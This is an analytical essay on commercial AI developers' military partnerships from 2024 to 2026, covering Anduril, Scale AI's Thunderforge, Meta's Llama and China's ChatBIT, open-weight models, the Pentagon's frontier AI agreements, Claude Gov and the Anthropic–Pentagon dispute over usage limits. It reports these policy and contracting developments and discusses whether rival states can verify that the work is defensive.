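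Anduril, the partner that sells to the military, did not disclose the financial terms of its deal with OpenAI. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) suggested that the deal might be linked to a new $100 million Pentagon contract under which Anduril would gather and organise battlefield data. An Anduril spokesperson said OpenAI's language model would help make such data usable for operators and analysts. The announcement promised "robust oversight" but did not specify who would provide it, or whether OpenAI would see how soldiers used its models.

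Anduril has since won more counter-drone work. In October 2025 the US Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose it to supply fire-control software, which directs weapons at drones (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). The next month the Army selected Anduril's Lattice platform for counter-drone operations. In a test, Lattice detected and intercepted drones autonomously, according to the OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025).

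The army's October announcement does not mention OpenAI, and it is not publicly known whether any of Anduril's fielded systems uses an OpenAI model. Even without a fielded product, the partnership's data would be useful for training models, because records of real drone attacks contain information that public text does not. A rival has no good way to tell whether the 2024 plan led to a weapon component, an assistant for analysts or nothing.

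### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds AI applications, to lead Thunderforge, a prototype system for planning whole military campaigns. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The system would also help them divide resources across a region and assess strategy, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

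Planners at such headquarters have to combine a lot of information about forces, supplies and the enemy. The Defense Innovation Unit, quoted by MeriTalk, said AI agents would simulate war games and planning scenarios to refine proposed courses of action. A staff officer could then compare more plans, and find more of their weaknesses, than a human team would have time for.

Defense One (2025) reported that Scale AI held the contract and that the Pentagon did not disclose its value. Anduril contributed Lattice, and the language models were to be "enabled by Microsoft", according to the official announcement reproduced by AI for Less Suffering. That phrase does not identify who developed the models. Microsoft was OpenAI's best-known reseller, but it also offered other companies' models. The developer could therefore be two companies away from the military customer, and how much of the work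 it could see would depend on its arrangements with Microsoft.

There is some evidence that Thunderforge got beyond the planning stage. According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, Indo-Pacific Command had run one exercise and was about to use its Thunderforge work in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said it was the first time the command had used online AI tools in this way. The article establishes use in training, but not in writing the command's actual war plans.

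Nobody presented Thunderforge as purely defensive, and doing so would have been hard, because software that plans supplies for troops defending an island could also do so for troops landing on one.

### Meta and soldiers' headsets

Meta listed Anduril among the contractors that could use its open-weight Llama models for national security, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. In May 2025, the two companies announced that they would also build headsets that overlay maps and sensor data on a soldier's view. Meta contributed its AI models and display technology from its consumer headset research, and Anduril contributed its Lattice software. They said they were funding the work privately.

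Anduril again dealt with the military, and in September 2025 the Army gave it a contract to develop a prototype headset system. The system is still some way from being issued to ordinary units. A headset does not need to send Meta any record of what a soldier sees or asks, and an army would have good reason to prevent this.

This partnership gave outsiders somewhat more to observe than the others did. A foreign attaché can recognise a combat helmet with a built-in display as military equipment, but cannot tell from looking at it how much of its technology is also used in gaming headsets.

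### Can an outsider tell drone defense from targeting?

OpenAI's executives defended the Anduril deal by calling it purely defensive. The distinction between defensive and offensive work matters morally, because shooting down an unmanned drone usually kills nobody and may save the people it was about to hit. A company can reasonably accept that work and refuse to help bomb buildings. This does not settle whether a rival state can verify that the work is purely defensive.

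A counter-drone system has to detect an object, decide whether it is a hostile drone or something harmless like a bird, track it, and offer the operator a way to stop it. A system for attacking vehicles follows nearly the same steps, since identifying an incoming drone means selecting a target for an interceptor. Lattice already handles more than one kind of target. In a base-protection project described by Janes, it tracked both drones and intruders on the ground and presented options for engaging them.

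The most visible difference between defensive and offensive uses of a model is the weapon it supports. A short-range interceptor beside an airfield cannot hit a distant city, and a rival with good satellites can often see where the interceptors are. Much as with Jervis's forts, the rival can then judge that the interceptors are defensive, but it cannot learn from them whether the same model also helps choose targets for Anduril's attack drones.

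Training might create a real difference in the model itself. A version trained heavily on drone tracks could be good at recognising drones and poor at finding tanks. OpenAI and Anduril could test for this, but a foreign government would need access to the model to do the same. Even with access, it could not rule out a second version trained on other data.

A rival that could confirm the model only helped shoot down drones might still worry, because defenses also protect advancing armies. In October 1973, Egyptian forces crossed the Suez Canal under cover of anti-aircraft missiles that kept the Israeli air force at a distance. Drone defenses could protect an invading force in the same way today.

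A defensive purpose does not guarantee close human control either. In late 2025, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a hypothetical attack in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides later gave starkly different accounts of a discussion about such a scenario. Almost everyone accepts missile defense as a purpose, but missiles leave so little time to respond that it is also one of the strongest arguments for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person.

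## Open models offered to defense users, 2024 to 2026

Anyone can copy an open-weight model to a machine with no internet connection, so it can run on classified networks without its developer's help. Anthropic, by contrast, needed Palantir and Amazon to get Claude onto those networks. Meta offered its Llama models to American defense agencies in November 2024, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with two more suppliers of open models, Nvidia and Reflection AI. Researchers linked to China's military had already started using Llama without seeking permission.

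### Why open weights suit a military

Questions to a closed model such as ChatGPT normally travel to a distant data centre. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) point out in *EdgeRunner 20B* that an enemy can destroy the data centre or cut the connection to it, and that secrecy rules keep classified material off public networks even in peacetime. An open model can avoid both problems by running on the army's own hardware, whether in a server room or on a laptop in the field.

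The army can also fine-tune the model on its own secret documents, which means continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples to shift its behaviour towards the new material. A method called LoRA reduces the computing resources needed by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training small extra matrices beside them. For example, if one layer contains a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, or 25 million in all, LoRA might train one matrix of 5,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 5,000, multiply them, and add the result to the original. The two small matrices contain 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as the original. A military laboratory can do this training itself, without showing the documents to any outside company.

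Once an army has an open model's weights, it can run the model without anyone's permission. The developer cannot see how the army uses the model and has no account to close if the army breaks the licence. Users can also train away any refusals the developer built in. The developer can sue only if it learns of the breach and a court has jurisdiction over the offender, which is unlikely with a Chinese military institute.

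A rival state can download the same open model that an army uses and test it for as long as it likes to learn what the base model is good at. It cannot do this with a closed model on a classified network. But the file does not show who else has a copy, and a start-up answering customers' emails may run the same one as a headquarters planning a bombing campaign. The army's retrained version would differ from the public one, and the difference would be good evidence of military use, but the army has strong reasons to keep that version secret.

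### ChatBIT, a Chinese military tool built on Llama

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to the report, they designed ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions, and they hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

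The researchers built ChatBIT, a small model, from a base model with 13 billion parameters and only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Reuters called the base model Llama 2 but gave its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama was released.

The evidence that ChatBIT worked well is thin. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) explains that the researchers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot derived from Llama. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue should pick up military wording, so a higher score does not prove better judgement. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. Reuters described the models ChatBIT outperformed as roughly 90% as capable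 as GPT-4, but that figure came from an earlier claim about Vicuna, and nobody showed that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4. The researchers also did not disclose whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized" and against company policy. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that they had added much capability. The company also argued that one "outdated" model mattered little compared with China's enormous spending on AI, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*.

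Meta was probably right about ChatBIT. But Cheung, who called Meta's licence restrictions "paper tigers", found other Chinese defense researchers using Llama 2 for work closer to combat. A team at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, had the model choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI agent made split-second adjustments. In simulation, this raised the jamming success score by about 25% to 31%. Researchers under Norinco, a weapons manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

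All of these projects are known because the researchers published papers about them. An army that published nothing could have done the same work without Meta or anyone else noticing.

### Meta opens Llama to American agencies and allies

Days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American agencies working on defense and national security, and their contractors, could use Llama, an exception to its licence's ban on military use. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), the announcement, does not mention the ban. It names 14 partners, including the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and Palantir and Scale AI.

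Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is much closer to combat.

Meta gave Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similar access to Llama in November 2024, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) also describes a pilot project with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command to speed up routine repairs.

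These governments could technically have used the models without Meta's permission, since the files were already public. The ban had mostly held back organisations that obey licences, such as American contractors and allied ministries, while the PLA's researchers ignored it. The best argument for Meta's decision is that lifting the ban for friendly governments removed that disadvantage.

The exceptions made Meta's published ban on military use a less reliable guide for outsiders. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, still described Llama 3's policy as prohibiting military applications in July 2025, eight months after Meta began making exceptions. Meta also said it would consider adding more countries "in consultation with the US government", which makes it look much like an arms exporter to countries left off the list.

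### Defense Llama and OpenAI's open models

Scale AI built Defense Llama from Llama 3. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes it as a fine-tuned model that helps users plan military operations and analyse an adversary's weaknesses. Like ChatBIT, it was an American base model further trained for military use, and the two models had overlapping purposes.

OpenAI followed on August 5, 2025, with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. AFP's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) presents the release as a challenge to American and Chinese competitors. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the models are released under a short usage policy and the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that does not ban military use.

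Within three months, the company EdgeRunner AI had retrained the smaller model for soldiers. This is the best documented defense use of gpt-oss. FitzGerald and colleagues at the company used one language model to summarise each document in a large military collection. A second model wrote questions and answers from the text, and a third approved, corrected or discarded them. This produced 1.6 million training records.

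They then compared the result, EdgeRunner 20B, with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading closed model of the time. Each model took four tests, covering infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The retraining barely reduced its general abilities.

Some of the ties are weak evidence of equality. The cyber test had only 142 questions, and at medium effort EdgeRunner 20B made about 39% more errors than GPT-5 there, a gap the test was too small to confirm. The medical results leaned the same way, and at high effort GPT-5 was clearly better. The company also keeps its test questions secret on national security grounds, though American service members can ask to audit them. (The model that graded the answers was itself a descendant of Llama.)

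A small company adapted a free OpenAI model that runs without a network to perform nearly as well as the best commercial model on much of what soldiers need to look up. Chinese engineers could do the same with that model and their own manuals. OpenAI would not know about either project unless someone published the work.

### Nvidia and Reflection in the Pentagon's agreements

Meta and OpenAI had made open models available to defense users. In May 2026 the Pentagon went further and included two suppliers of open models, Nvidia and Reflection, in its agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described open source as "a new effort here at the department" and said the aim was to avoid relying on any one partner. Open weights serve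 that aim well because a supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon cannot take back a copy the Pentagon already has.

Nvidia agreed to supply its Nemotron models, which can act as agents on multi-step tasks. TechSpot notes that the Pentagon can inspect these models and modify them for particular defense uses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open source improves security.

Reflection had not released any model when it signed. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in 2024, and its later backers include Nvidia. That same May it agreed to supply the Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories include those that design nuclear weapons. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the company also had a partnership to build a "sovereign AI cloud" in South Korea.

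Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, in October. Turing Post reports that Beam has about 501 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, the same licence as OpenAI's open models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the company published the weights, training recipes, and tools for measuring how a user's changes affect the model's safety guardrails. Reflection had a classified-network agreement while also giving the public, including foreign armies, the model and instructions for adapting it. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether it runs Beam as released or its own version.

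### A gift to rivals or a common good?

The objection to open release is that a rival's military will use whatever American companies publish and no licence will stop it, as ChatBIT and the jamming research show. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters there was no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". In August 2026 the US government announced that it would review new frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but it exempted open models, including Chinese ones. An executive quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* said the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

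How much a rival gains from an open model depends on what it already has. In 2023, Llama helped Chinese researchers a great deal. By October 2026, Chinese companies dominated open models, and in Reflection's own tests Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, released in July by the Beijing company Z.ai (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). FutureSearch puts Beam tenth among open-weight models on the independent Artificial Analysis index. The PLA gains very little from an American model that is no better than the Chinese ones it can already download. The objection now applies mainly to models stronger than anything China has, and American companies mostly keep those closed.

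Supporters of open models also make a positive case. Clegg predicted that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it did with the Linux operating system, and argued that it should be American. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint statement signed by Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Reflection and others, promises benefits "shared broadly across our economy" and continued American leadership. Both are arguments for a shared technology led by America, and a Chinese official could accept sharing the technology but dislike American leadership of it.

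A less nationalistic version of the argument is stronger. If everyone can download a model, having it gives no state an advantage. A rival can also check what the model can do, and has less reason to treat the model itself as an American weapon. Open weights may also make the developer less important in a war, since an army that runs Llama on its own laptops would not lose it if an enemy disabled Meta's data centres. This applies less to Amazon and Microsoft, which host Llama for governments on their secure clouds.

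But equal access does not remove the security dilemma. If a model helps the side that strikes first, sharing it gives both sides that help and leaves each just as unsure of the other's plans. Jervis thought this combination was the most dangerous. The model is also only one part of a military system, and a poorer rival with the same model would lack the Maven Smart System data that the Pentagon can combine with it.

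### Meta's offer in late 2026

Meta no longer releases its strongest models openly. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, a break with its open Llama models that it suggested would be temporary (The Next Web, 2026). In August it partly reversed course with Glimmer, a series of smaller open models trained to imitate Muse Spark, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote about the disadvantages American developers face against Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). On October 15 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model to date (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The more advanced Muse Wonder remains proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

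Meta's offer of Llama seems to stand. In May 2026, Axios still listed Llama as available to federal agencies through the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing office. But the permissions Meta gave in 2024 and 2025 named only Llama, so defense use of Muse Spark Open depends on that model's own licence. Meta was not among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements. A military that wants Muse Wonder would have to negotiate with Meta, which could set conditions or refuse to supply it.

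## Government contracts and government editions, 2025

A military can download an open model without signing anything, but it needs an agreement to use a closed one. Through 2024, the Pentagon mostly got closed models from intermediaries such as Palantir and Microsoft. In June and July 2025, it signed agreements directly with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Developers were also selling government editions, which are versions of their commercial models adapted for national security users, and offering AI to civilian agencies for a dollar or less.

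A rival could now find the developers in the Pentagon's contract lists, but it was harder to find out what they had agreed to do and whether a government edition was really a different product from the public one.

### The four agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed a contract with OpenAI in June. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) the next day that more frontier companies would follow within weeks, and on July 14 the office announced contracts with three more, including Google, which had given up its Project Maven contract seven years earlier after its employees protested.

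Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, and the published descriptions were almost identical. According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), each company would "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means administration and other office work. The list names AIQ Phase LLC, a little-known San Francisco company, in place of xAI, so a search for "xAI" would have found nothing there. The CDAO's press release did name xAI.

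The choice of xAI surprised people. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Musk had just spent months in the White House cutting federal spending, and that Grok had recently produced antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". The Office of Senator Warren (2025) quoted a former Pentagon contracting official as saying the award "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had spent months considering other firms. Warren asked whether Musk had received undue consideration. She also saw no sign that the contract limited what he could do with national security data.

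With xAI included, few leading American developers still had no military ties. Meta was not among the four companies, but it was already offering Llama to defense agencies.

### What counts as a prototype

All four are "prototype other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as a flexible but legally binding way for the Pentagon to fund research and new technology without all the regulations that apply to traditional contracts.

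The legal definition of "prototype" covers much more than test machines in a laboratory. In the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the term includes a business process, a demonstration that something is useful in operations, and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". If the Pentagon tries a chatbot that millions of people already use on supply records, that is a prototype project, so the label does not indicate how close a technology is to use in the field.

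The law also lets the Pentagon give a company a production contract without holding another competition, if it chose the company competitively for the prototype and the company completed the project. For a production contract above $100 million, a senior official must notify Congress and state in writing that awarding it this way is essential to national security.

Such projects must be directly relevant to making the Pentagon's staff more effective at their mission or to improving the armed forces' equipment and systems. A foreign lawyer could therefore conclude from the legal form alone that the work had a defense purpose. But payroll software might also meet this test, so the lawyer could not tell from the form whether the work was for office use or combat.

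### Two million dollars or two hundred million

The Pentagon initially obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 under each of the four agreements. That was about 1% of each agreement's ceiling, the most the Pentagon can pay under it. In total, it had committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million.

Public records show little growth since then. *HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts, still listed OpenAI's total as about $2 million at the end of March 2026. By then, the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its recorded value by one dollar. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same total for Anthropic as of August 2025.

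These records may be incomplete because other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending, the government's public spending website, as Poulson pointed out in a Substack newsletter. In October 2025, under a lesser-known agreement, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI for what HigherGov lists as "AI platform training". That was more than the Pentagon had committed under the "$200 million" agreement.

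These sums are small relative to the companies' revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year, or about $2 million an hour.

The Pentagon's small payments are a poor guide to how useful the models are to the military, though a foreign government might find it reassuring that the company plainly does not depend on them. When an arms maker develops a missile, its government normally pays for most of the work, so the cost gives outsiders some idea of the effort. But investors and civilian customers had already paid to develop Claude and GPT-4, so the Pentagon only had to pay for adapting and using them.

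### What the companies were to build

According to the CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses other software to carry out a series of steps with some independence. For instance, an agent might read an aircraft's maintenance report, check whether a depot has the part, fill in the order and leave it for an officer to sign. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense described assistants like this for routine tasks that people had been doing.

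OpenAI's own examples of the work were mild. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* mentions analysing purchasing data and "proactive cyber defense", and TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* adds access to healthcare for service members. Google was to provide its AI chips, software for building agents, and isolated systems approved for secret and top-secret data. Anthropic planned to work with Pentagon teams to fine-tune its models' output on the department's data.

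The Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support. Albon noted that the department had previously talked about using AI for intelligence analysis, military campaigns, logistics and data collection. Doug Matty, the head of the CDAO, said in the announcement that commercial AI would support "our warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and business systems.

At least some use went well beyond office work. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, separately from Anthropic's partnership with Palantir.

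The military also had ways to get these models outside the four agreements. In the same announcement, the CDAO said that headquarters staff could use many of the latest models through an Army system run by the company Ask Sage, and that others could use them in Maven Smart System.

### What the released papers add

In September 2026, The Intercept published findings from over 400 pages of contract documents, which it had obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The applications included logistics, military intelligence, "warfighting" and automated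 decisions. These prototypes became the basis of the tools later used on classified networks.

The stated aim is blunt, but it should not have surprised a foreign government, because the public notices had already mentioned warfighting and Matty had spoken in July 2025 of keeping a "strategic advantage over our adversaries". The papers reveal more about how closely the companies and the military work together. All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision that lets data pass in both directions. A company that learns how its model performs on military problems is doing more than selling software. It could use what it learns to improve later models, depending on terms that outsiders cannot fully read.

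The clearest evidence on company engineers is OpenAI's February 2026 contract for classified networks, which places OpenAI engineers within the military to help government staff install and use its system. These engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run American military operations. An engineer there would see far more of how officers use the model than OpenAI could see from San Francisco, which may make misuse easier to notice. The arrangement also puts OpenAI employees alongside the people who plan and fight wars, and a rival would reasonably count that against any claim that the company is separate from the military.

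Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers appeared to be the first to detail the extent of this collaboration. She also argued that they cast doubt on the companies' promises not to build autonomous weapons, because the companies had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. This second argument is weaker, because the term can also describe an agent that orders spare parts by itself, and the published excerpts do not show that it meant weapons.

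The Pentagon blacked out large parts of the documents, including the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 2026 contract. The documents released on Google and xAI have no such section. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

### Claude Gov

The Pentagon was using Claude Gov, Anthropic's government edition, for several months before it signed with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had used these "dedicated models for national security users" through Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

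Claude Gov refuses fewer requests that involve classified material. An ordinary chatbot might take a document marked "secret" for a leak and decline to summarise it. That refusal makes sense for an anonymous member of the public, but it makes the chatbot useless to an analyst who reads such documents all day. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

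On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitoring tool, which gives each prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block a request or change how the model behaves.

The Pentagon would understandably want this arrangement, because a monitor that could intervene might cut off a headquarters during an operation, and one that reported to Anthropic would take secrets off the network. But the arrangement leaves any check on misuse to the government itself.

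The Pentagon was comfortable with the arrangement in 2025, including the usage limits it later rejected. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In June 2025, Claude received approval for impact levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified data.

### How different is a government edition?

The public record does not show how far Claude Gov differs from the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic could have produced the differences described so far by changing only the instructions and filters around the model, leaving its parameters alone, or by training a copy of the commercial model further, as EdgeRunner did with OpenAI's open model. It could also have trained a new model from the start, but that is very unlikely given the cost. The court's phrase "dedicated models" suggests that Anthropic changed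 the parameters, but it does not indicate by how much.

Little is also known about the behaviour Anthropic trained into it. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" setting out the values and conduct it wants from Claude. Reason, an American magazine, points out that the company has not disclosed the modified versions of this constitution for its government models, which The Verge reported had "looser guardrails". Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the magazine he considered xAI a bigger problem because it has published very little about the values of any of its models.

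A separate military product reassures a rival only if the rival can distinguish it from the commercial product and the military uses only the military product. A rival can buy a subscription to test the commercial model, but it cannot access the government edition to compare them. The military also does not use the government edition exclusively. When Anthropic announced its Pentagon agreement, it offered both Claude Gov and Claude for Enterprise, its ordinary business product.

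Claude Gov and commercial Claude are probably similar, since government and commercial customers need models with much the same skills. When Anthropic improves commercial Claude, it can build the next Claude Gov from the better model. A rival worried about American military AI would therefore have good reason to watch the commercial releases.

### OpenAI, xAI and the civilian agencies

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government alongside its Pentagon agreement in June 2025. According to The Washington Times, it promised government customers custom models for national security and information about its future plans. OpenAI has disclosed less about these models than is known about Claude Gov. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives some indication of what the Pentagon wanted from them. It describes a contract document, whose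 status is disputed, that called for "minimal refusal rates".

xAI announced Grok for Government on the day of its own Pentagon award. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that the company was also setting up a unit to win government business. Axios (2025), in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, reported that xAI's products went on sale to federal buyers at the same time.

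The companies sold to civilian agencies through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing office. In August 2025 the GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could buy Claude for $1. According to Sacra's *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal*, xAI later offered federal agencies 18 months of Grok for 42 cents. These prices bring in almost no money, so the companies were presumably hoping that officials would get used to their products and later pay for them.

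The civilian deals make the word "government" less informative. A courthouse clerk and an analyst studying missile sites could both truthfully say they use the government version of Claude. The GSA's announcement covers Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, while the federal court in California describes the same deal as one for Claude Gov. The judge conflated the two government product names, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same.

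Military and civilian buying were also connected. The CDAO said it was working with the GSA to use the whole government's buying power for AI and computing. As a result, an outsider cannot tell whether a purchase is civilian or military from which office signed the deal.

### People who moved between the companies and the military

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board of directors. Nakasone is a retired general who had led Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. When Cyber Command signed its $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI the following year, its former chief was on the company's board. Poulson raised the question of a conflict of interest. There is no evidence that Nakasone influenced the award, but a suspicious government would notice the connection.

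The Army went further in 2025 by making executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir officers in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201. Unlike a retired general on a company's board, a reserve officer belongs to the military and the company at the same time. The Army announced the appointments, so rivals can learn of them without spying. The appointments are strong evidence of close ties between the organisations, but weak evidence about their products. Armies have long recruited doctors and engineers as reservists, and a hospital doesn't become a military one because some of its doctors are reservists.

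The most senior official to make the move was Dan Driscoll, who resigned as secretary of the army in September 2026 after reported clashes with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Two months later, OpenAI hired him as senior counselor for national security modernization (Rogelberg 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). His job is to advise OpenAI's government and business partners on using AI for the security of the United States and its allies. Gwanhoo Lee of American University told Fortune that the appointment continued OpenAI's practice of hiring important officials to strengthen its dealings with government agencies.

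Driscoll said he was joining to help put the technology to work responsibly. As army secretary, he had pushed the Pentagon to buy the same commercial software that ordinary businesses use instead of commissioning custom military programs.

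## The 2026 dispute over "any lawful use"

Throughout 2025 the Pentagon used Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 it decided that AI suppliers should no longer set their own limits. Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions, and on February 27 the government announced that it was barring the company from federal work. The same day, OpenAI signed an agreement to supply the military's classified networks.

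Anthropic sued, and its two cases put emails, memoranda and sworn statements on the public record, where foreign governments can also read them. These documents are the best evidence so far of how effective a supplier's usage limits are when the customer is a powerful state.

### The demand and the two limits

The disagreement began in the fall of 2025 over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. During talks about adding Claude to the portal, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". This account of the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which based it almost entirely on undisputed facts.

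On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His AI strategy memorandum required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a term lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits from the supplier. Hegseth put the requirement under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

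Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, for different reasons. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Because that judgement is about the technology, a better model could change it.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly because it believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully buys phone-location records for a whole city. Lawmakers had little reason to worry about such purchases when nobody had time to read all the records, but a model could go through them in an afternoon and list everyone who attended a protest. Under an "any lawful use" term, Anthropic would have no contractual ground to object.

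Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed each other about these points from December 4 to March 4 and traded draft contract language. The judge found the private talks consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

The dispute was sharper in public. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February.

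### Two opposed threats

On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth in person. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and later described the meeting to the court. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns, and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or that anyone might tamper with it.

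Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened that if the company refused, the Pentagon might designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defense needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

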